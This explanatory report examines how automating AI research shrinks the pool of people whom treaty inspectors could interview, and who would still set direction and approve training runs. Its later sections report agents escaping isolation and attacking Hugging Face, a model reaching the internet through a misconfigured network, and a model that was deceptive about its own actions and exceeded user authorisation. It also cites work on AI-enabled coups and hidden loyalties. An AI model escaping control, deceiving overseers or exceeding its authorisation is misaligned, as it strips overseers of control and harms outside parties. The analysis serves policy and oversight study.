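# The people still needed when AI does AI research, and their use in treaty monitoring

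## What is personnel-based monitoring, and why does automated research weaken it?

Personnel-based monitoring is a way of checking whether a state complies with an international agreement by relying on what people disclose, on purpose or by accident, rather than on devices or satellites. An engineer may report a violation, a manager may contradict a colleague in an interview, or a foreign intelligence service may recruit someone with access. Arms control has long used such evidence, and several proposals for an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would too.

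Personnel-based monitoring depends on people who know about the research being done. AI developers are now handing parts of their research to AI systems, which can propose experiments, write the code, run it and interpret the results. If that continues, a state that wants to secretly break an agreement may need far fewer researchers, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to question.

### What an agreement might restrict

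Developers create or improve a large AI model in a training run, one continuous use of many specialised chips. The chips are expensive and sit in large buildings, which makes them natural targets for regulation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of violation: datacenters that exceed an agreed size or number or are in the wrong place, and training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computation. Computation is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit new training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The ban would start at about a tenth of the computation used to train the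 most powerful systems of 2024, which Wasil and colleagues put at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Limits on computation become less effective as researchers learn to get the same capability from less computation. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or would undermine the agreement. These restrictions are harder to check than limits on computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of them with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Evidence from people probably matters more for rules on research than for rules on chips.

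*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several milder rules: mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards during development and deployment, public disclosure of models, shared access to them, limits on military models, and a halt to any model whose risks nobody can manage. To check compliance with any of these, an inspector must first establish which models, data and code a developer used.

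### Why each side would want proof

A state that holds back its AI development while a rival carries on may lose ground and still face the danger it hoped to avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's controls and carries out a deadly cyberattack. The United States and China would both prefer to slow down, but each worries that the other will race ahead, so each needs a way to check that the other is slowing down too.

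How much checking a government will accept is a political matter. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that called for intrusive inspection.

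Daley's example for AI is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size. A declaration here is a formal statement that the inspecting state or agency can test against other evidence. Daley adds that, under any proposal of this kind, the leading state has little reason to accept inspection if it expects its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage.

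### The present state of diplomacy

As of late November 2026, no treaty that limits AI development is in force. The nearest thing to one is a dialogue between the United States and China. In September they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Neither of the quoted texts contains a limit on development or a means of checking one.

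Even the incident channel needs further work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement covers the use of AI in war but not the development of AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The detailed ideas about verification come from researchers,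 and governments have not adopted any of them in a treaty.

### Three ways of learning from people

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence activities. These last three can in principle help with every part of verification, from confirming that a developer trained a model as claimed to finding a hidden cluster, a large group of AI chips that the inspected state has not reported.

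A whistleblower programme is an agreed arrangement that gives staff a safe way, and a reason, to report violations. Employees may not recognise a false claim if they don't know what their company has told the inspecting body. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see some of these claims in confidence. They also propose that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, because a state could otherwise silence its engineers by cutting off their contact with inspectors. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards are further options.

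Unlike whistleblowers, people in interviews may reveal a violation without meaning to. Employees who agree on a false story may struggle to tell it convincingly and consistently when inspectors question them. The inspected state will worry that its staff might give away trade or military secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting questions to a narrow scope agreed by both sides. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

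National intelligence activities, unlike the other two, can work without the inspected state's cooperation. They include recruiting human sources, but also intercepting communications and breaking into computers, which need not involve talking to anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. States with weak intelligence services might have to rely on stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, since each has its own reasons to do so.

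Such methods are common in the literature but not universal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Five included whistleblower protections, and four included human intelligence or interviews.

### Large groups and secrets

All three methods rely on the premise that a large group of people will find it hard to collude without someone disclosing or leaking the secret. To show how large these groups are, Baker and colleagues counted the names in the contributor lists that three developers published with their models.

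| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined "contributor" differently, so the gap in contributor counts between GPT-4 and Gemini may reflect who was credited as much as who did the work. The GPT-4 figures leave out Microsoft, which supplied the infrastructure. All three lists probably omit people who could expose certain violations, such as the staff who build and maintain datacenters, employees of suppliers, and product teams, so the counts may understate the number of potential witnesses. They may also include people who could not recognise a violation. Under compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part needed for their own task, someone could prepare data for a prohibited training run without ever learning its size or purpose.

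Suppose that everyone who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 94% for 287 people and about 25% for 29. If the violator keeps all 287 people but chooses them so carefully that each has only a 0.1% chance of talking, the result is again about 25%. These percentages are invented for illustration, and real employees are not independent of one another, since a threat that silences one may silence the whole team. Still, a violator can make exposure less likely by using fewer people or more loyal ones.

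Baker and colleagues call these methods simple but of unclear reliability. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware, whereas precise external monitoring of chips might require producing and installing millions of devices. Scher and Thiergart judge that the programmes and interviews could both be ready in under a year, while most of the other mechanisms in their survey need years of research first. If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to rely heavily on personnel-based monitoring.

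Personnel-based monitoring may be unreliable against a determined state, which could confine the violation to a small group of vetted employees and keep them under surveillance. Wasil and colleagues likewise name secrecy and small organisations as the ways to evade whistleblowing. No trial has established how often such evasion would succeed; Baker and colleagues based their assessment on published literature and 18 interviews with experts.

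Even imperfect human sources can make cheating harder, because evading the technical layers also takes people. Someone has to find a weakness in a chip, tamper with the chip or alter its design. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would by default learn of a change to an existing chip design, since it requires several rounds of approval, a paper trail and physical tests.

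### What automation changes

Baker and colleagues warn that automation could make personnel-based monitoring less effective by reducing the number of people needed to develop and deploy AI. A state would then be able to do the work with a small team, which is less likely to leak than a large one. It could also choose the team's members more carefully, since 20 loyal specialists are easier to find than 500.

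Scher expects that by the time any agreement enters into force, AI systems will probably do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research and development. Contributor lists from GPT-4's generation would then be a poor guide to the number of potential informants. Falling hardware needs also weaken personnel-based monitoring by making smaller facilities viable. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that such facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

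Automation does help inspectors in some ways. Scher points out that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than doing the same to researchers. But AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, so an inspector may not know that a system exists.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that developers could be required to train their automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this training or omit it, but someone would have to do that, and that person would know the training was missing.

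Some people could remain involved in AI development even if AI systems take over the engineering. Baker and colleagues give three examples: the leaders of organisations, the staff who build or maintain datacenters, and the people who oversee AI systems in use, especially if rules demand substantial human oversight. They do not estimate how many people would remain or examine how easily a state could do without each group. The value of personnel-based monitoring after automation depends on both, and on what the remaining people could tell an inspector.

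## Which parts of AI development still need people?

There is no agreed list of the work that goes into AI development, so it is hard to say who would remain after automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the two main research jobs at leading developers. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing time. Research engineers write code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. A developer also has to raise money, hire people, buy or rent hardware and keep that hardware running. *When AI Builds AI* summarises a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI company staff, officials, academics and people from civil society.

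### The chain of tasks

AI development starts when someone chooses a goal and allocates computing time to it. Researchers then design experiments, run them and judge the results. If the results look good, someone approves a large training run. Other staff operate the cluster, keep the site powered, order the hardware and pay for it.

AI systems have taken over the most work in the middle of the chain, which is engineering. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift at that company. Researchers there increasingly use agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) to monitor runs and solve technical problems. Fewer people now attend the office hours that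 several teams set up for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team has stopped holding them.

People and AI systems share the work of designing experiments and judging results. Developers use language models on a massive scale to grade answers and filter training data, which once took human judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts. At OpenAI, though, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

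People also still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. To see what its agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a list of more than sixty research tasks from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. (O\*NET is a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations.) High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that the agents produced. But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so agents could do a good deal of planning and it would still be a small share of the text.

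Much less information is available about the end of the chain, such as who arranges electricity, chip purchases and finance. Epoch AI's list gives little idea of this because it covers the research workflow, including the health of large clusters. With AI's help, Anthropic's lawyers now process more contracts and its accounts staff process more invoices, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

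### What the measurements show

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves its work. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

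Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or 4, and none had reached level 5. By definition, a human still supervises every level 4 task, so the 26% figure doesn't mean there are 26% fewer possible witnesses. However, a supervisor may know less about the work than someone who did it by hand.

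Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI calls its own scale quite subjective.

A task's share of the work can also differ from its importance. Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, who described hypotheses as quick to form and experiments as slow to implement, but both as crucial. AI systems could take over most of the hours in such a job while a person still decided where the research goes. This would be fairly good news for an inspector, since the person who chose the direction knows more about its purpose than the person who debugged the code.

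OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, however, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

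OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't describe research as a whole. The published count of interventions doesn't distinguish brief corrections from rescues of failing tasks.

The best outside check so far is an analysis of Anthropic published in November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had access to unpublished results and interviewed staff between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with high uncertainty. Staff used the models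 mainly as assistants. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to speed up. Developers would probably make the same argument to an inspector.

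In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. These estimates don't measure the company's overall progress, and staff impressions are also unreliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. An inspector who asks employees how much of their work AI does may therefore get sincere answers that are badly wrong.

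### Four reasons a person stays

The most common reason for keeping a person in a job today is that AI can't yet do it well enough, and better models would remove that reason. Four other reasons could remain: the work is physical, a law or contract requires a responsible human, outside parties will deal only with people, or those in charge want to keep control. Each is useful to an inspector only to the extent that a state determined to cheat couldn't remove the person anyway.

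Physical work is the hardest part of AI development to do without people. Software can diagnose a failed component, but someone has to replace it. A government can't remove that need by decree, but it can choose who does the work, for example by using military technicians and telling them little.

People disagree about how long physical jobs would outlast research jobs. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it obvious that AI capable of doing AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected that it would first need costly data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, AI could do the research for a time while people still maintain the buildings.

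A legal requirement offers much less protection. Chan and colleagues note that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Such a rule could keep people involved at companies that obey it, but a government that is already breaking a treaty can exempt a secret project from its own laws. A contract with a foreign company is harder to escape because the government can't rewrite it alone, though the government can look for a domestic supplier.

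Much the same is true of outside parties who insist on dealing with a person. A bank or chip seller may want someone to sign an agreement and take responsibility for it. A state can order its own banks and utilities to cooperate without asking questions, but it can't order a foreign manufacturer to do so. Even when a human contact is required, one trusted person can replace a whole department if AI systems prepare the contracts and invoices for that person to sign.

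Unlike the other reasons for keeping people, the wish for control comes from the violator. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with significant additional restrictions. A government that builds a powerful AI system in secret would presumably also want people it trusts to be able to stop the system. It could do without those people, but it would risk losing the advantage that the project was supposed to bring.

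Control may need very few people, though. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week, but most went to further automated review. Only about 50 cases a week reached a human, few enough for a small team to read. Toner and colleagues also expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike losing oversight. A state that believes it is in a race might accept less supervision than a company would.

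The results below come from applying these tests to each task in the chain. They are inferences, since no state is publicly known to have run a secret project this way.

| Task | Lasting reason for a person | Could a determined state do without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Control | Unlikely to want to, but a few leaders are enough |
| Allocating computing time | Control | Mostly, once leaders have set the priorities |
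| Designing and running experiments | None, if AI becomes good enough | Yes |
| Judging results | Control | Mostly, but leaders may want an adviser they trust |
| Approving large runs | Control, sometimes law | It could drop the procedure more easily than the decision |
| Operating the cluster | Physical work | Not for repairs |
| Keeping the site powered | Physical work | No, but it can choose and isolate the staff |
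| Buying hardware | Outside parties, contracts | Only if it controls the supplier, and rarely entirely |
| Paying for it | Outside parties, law | It could cut the number to a few officials |

The jobs that most of today's researchers hold are the least protected from automation, so the contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted would shrink the most. The people at either end of the chain would remain, but they differ greatly in what they know. Unlike a leader, an electrician may not know what the project is for, only how much power it draws.

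### Roles that survive out of habit

Some people stay in a process because nobody has redesigned it. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise key findings. Human researchers need them, but AI systems might have other ways of passing on what they have learned. The researcher who writes the memos could then become unnecessary even if no AI system learns to write better ones.

It is often hard to tell a necessary role from a habitual one. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today. People could be making decisions the agents can't make, or the agents could be waiting for approvals that almost always come. Measuring how often the person changes the outcome would help show which. If a reviewer approves nearly everything and the few rejections make no difference, the state loses nothing by removing the reviewer. OpenAI's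 count of interventions doesn't show whether people were necessary either, because it doesn't include how many tasks would have failed without the interventions.

Automation also creates work. At Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. As AI tools spread, the share of junior staff in technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. With fewer beginners and more supervision, the workforce would be smaller and more senior, and each person would probably know more about the purpose of the work.

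A secret project would probably need fewer people than a commercial developer. It has no customers to support or products to advertise, and it could skip any step that exists only because human colleagues once needed it. An inspector who estimates its staff from a commercial developer's organisation chart is therefore likely to overestimate the number of witnesses.

Even at a declared company, the payroll could be a misleading guide to who still contributes to the research. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation moves quickly, companies may sideline employees before hiring and firing patterns change. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding needed to spot errors. They could still be interviewed, but they might not recognise a violation in their own project.

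### Is full automation near?

People who expect full automation soon can point to the speed of recent change. Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon play a larger part at Anthropic.

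Sceptics reply that AI systems have been automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. METR acknowledged that its index measures such tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. If the remaining tasks are of a different kind, rapid progress so far only means that developers will reach the difficult ones sooner.

The CSET workshop produced four models of how automation could proceed:

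- In the "explosion" version of the productivity-multiplier model, AI takes over a growing fraction of research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Human involvement drops towards zero.
- In the "fizzle" version, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the results aren't good enough to keep the cycle going, and capabilities level off early.
- The Amdahl's law model takes its name from a rule in computing: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less if other parts stay slow. Here, AI never masters certain tasks, and people remain closely involved.
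- In the expanding pie model, progress keeps demanding new kinds of contribution that only people can make, so researchers remain central even if progress is fast.

The fizzle model deserves more attention than it gets in personnel-based monitoring. In this model, a developer can automate most of its research and still end up with fairly modest AI, so inspectors would lose witnesses even without an intelligence explosion. People who doubt that AI will become vastly more capable may overlook this risk because they assume that researchers will keep their jobs.

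New evidence may not settle the disagreement in time. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away results that seemed to favour the other. In 2025, for example, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One side attributed this to a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while the other blamed poor software tools that developers would soon fix.

Tests of AI capability have a similar gap. The workshop ranked research tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warn that data on the highest-level tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation.

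The measurements of 2026 show AI systems moving quickly up the lower rungs and give no good reason to expect them to stop there. But they don't show that AI can choose a research programme or judge its results as well as the best people can. Even without knowing which camp is right, negotiators can see that an agreement meant to last ten years would be fragile if it depended on a large research staff, because much of that staff disappears in two of the four models.

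### Measuring who remains

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would make such changes easier to see. Some measure the capabilities of AI systems in experiments. Others measure what happens inside companies, including the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Several could help an inspector work out which people are still there to question.

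Headcount by team and seniority is one of the easiest measures to collect, since personnel departments already have the records, but it is also easy to misread. A company may cut staff because it has run short of money, and it may hire more as AI makes each researcher more productive. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a rising headcount wouldn't show that automation is far away.

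Software could instead record how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and employees may object to the surveillance. Financial data are less intrusive. If computing takes a growing share of research spending, a company is probably relying more on machines and less on staff, though it may just have bought more chips.

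Another metric covers the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing time between teams. For each decision, staff would report whether AI had supplied the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Companies could add these questions to the forms they already use to approve training runs. The answers would help to show whether people are making the decisions or only signing off on them. But researchers might understate the role of AI to protect their reputations, and companies would regard the answers as highly sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting.

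Outsiders working inside AI companies could check some of these reports. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who would have access to internal processes and data comparable to its employees'. That arrangement is voluntary and isn't part of any treaty.

The most directly useful metric for an inspector may be a list of which actions AI systems may take alone and which need a person's approval or review. For every action that needs approval or review, there should be a person the inspector can ask about it. If the company later lets AI systems take one of those actions alone, the inspector learns that the action no longer has a potential witness. The list would describe only official policy, so the inspector would have to compare it with computer logs and with what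 the approvers and reviewers say they actually do.

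## Who sets direction and approves training runs?

An approver is a person who must consent before a project can start a training run or use a large block of computing time. Approvers usually know what a run is for and roughly how many chips it will use, so they could tell an inspector more than most engineers. The leaders above them decide what the project is trying to achieve. At AI companies the two groups overlap, and both are small.

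### How a run gets permission

Developers publish more about their safety reviews than about how staff propose a run and obtain chips for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave one of the few public descriptions of chip allocation on a podcast in October 2025. At the time, chief executive Sam Altman and applications head Fidji Simo divided the company's chips between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research allocated the research portion, and a small team moved chips to new projects as old ones wound down. A researcher who wanted a large run therefore had to persuade only a handful of people. The team that moved the chips would have seen a project receive a large block of them, even without being told why.

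The safety review is a separate step. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group can recommend approving a release, doing further tests or strengthening protections.

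Most of that process concerns the release of a model. It also applies to training if a model under development becomes capable enough to cross a "Critical" risk threshold. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out three stages for a model: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model forward, and the board committee may oversee them, so some decisions might reach neither body.

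In September OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares the ideal version of this documentation to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but treats that standard as an aspiration.

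A third document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lets it continue developing a model if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. An inspector could compare this record with the approver's own account. However, the framework doesn't identify the approver, and it mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, so a secret project could fall outside it.

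Anthropic has used a shorter approval chain. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on whether safeguards were good enough. They then shared those decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some directors.

More people can stop a run than can start one. OpenAI runs automated monitors on its most capable models during reinforcement learning and during tests that involve tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.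 Staff on call may therefore know about a run they had no part in approving.

The US government has no comparable role. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, it voluntarily told the administration, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

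### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI's pauses offer a rare view of these decisions in practice. In July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then examined each workload before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

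Several executives explained the pauses in public. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An inspector would want to interview these executives, but their statements don't establish who decided to pause the runs. *Path to Astra* doesn't name the person who allowed the largest run to restart either.

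The leaders seem to have had real discretion. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model that might be Critical, but the company had not yet specified them, so someone had to decide how much protection was enough. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework. Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

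Less senior people also made important decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compiled a timeline of the weeks before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious agent activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. An inspector who interviewed only the executives might never learn about the incident responders' advice.

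The board committee's role is less clear. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring allow the committee to halt releases, but OpenAI has not published the exact scope of the committee's powers, so it is unclear whether it could also stop a training run. Not For Private Gain notes that the members are part-time and found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

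On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's November post. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, as quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the commentator thezvi.

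Pauses are useful for inspectors to ask about in interviews because the questions are specific: who asked for the pause, what evidence they had, and who ended it. Several people should be able to answer, and their answers should agree. A secret project would not announce its pauses, but its leaders would have the same reasons to pause if they feared losing control of their system.

### What is known about China

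Much less is public about approvals at Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that any of his researchers could use the company's training cluster without approval, and that management directed more resources to an idea once it showed promise. If DeepSeek still works this way, nobody has to approve its small experiments, and leaders get involved only as a project grows.

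Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require some providers of public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Developers don't have to do either to train a model for internal use. The state can still influence research through funding, procurement and access to computing power, but it is unclear whether any official approves individual training runs.

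Some Chinese researchers support human approval in principle. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University, discusses a red line proposed by an international group of scientists, that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Their support is little evidence of how Chinese companies work today. An inspecting body would probably need each state to declare who its approvers are, since it could not identify them from a Californian company's documents.

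### Why someone has to remain at the top

AI systems may come to choose the experiments, write the code and judge the results, but somebody still has to want the outcome and commit chips, electricity and money to it. If a state deliberately breaks an agreement, at least one person acting for that state must have decided to do so. This remains true however capable AI becomes, because a violation that no such person chose would not be the state's deliberate act.

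This argument guarantees only that one person makes one decision, perhaps years before an inspector arrives. A leader could assign a site to an AI system, tell it to build the most capable model it can, and never hear about the individual runs. That leader could reveal that the project exists and what it is for, but might not know how much computation it has used. The argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a person is still needed to set direction than to the claim that a person is still needed to approve training runs.

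### How approval could become empty

Approval can become a formality without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI system proposes 40 runs a week with well-written summaries, and the approver accepts all of them. The approver could then tell an inspector only what the summaries contained. A treaty could require a human signature, but ensuring that the signatory understands the run would be harder. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. They recommend that developers fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and that they not let AI assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

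At OpenAI and Anthropic, automated systems already review possible problems found in monitoring before they reach a person. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. People then learn about a run mainly from what AI systems pass on.

Leaders could also delegate the decision itself by giving an AI system a monthly budget of computing time to divide between runs. The person who approved the budget would still know its size, but the people who used to argue over how to spend it, and who would have remembered the arguments, would no longer be involved.

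The most serious possibility is that the group at the top shrinks because its members no longer need anyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but they argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace these people. They describe how a project could then develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, and how a chief executive could direct AI systems to build hidden loyalties into their successors without anyone else knowing.

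Davidson and colleagues write about coups, but their reasoning also applies to treaty violations. A government that wants to cheat depends on staff who might refuse to help or reveal the cheating, though it would need less from them than a coup would, since it already holds power. The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields, along with robots that can do physical work. Davidson and colleagues say this is far beyond the systems of 2025. Until something like it exists, leaders still need people, including those who would make the AI systems loyal. Inspectors may have their best opportunity before that work is finished.

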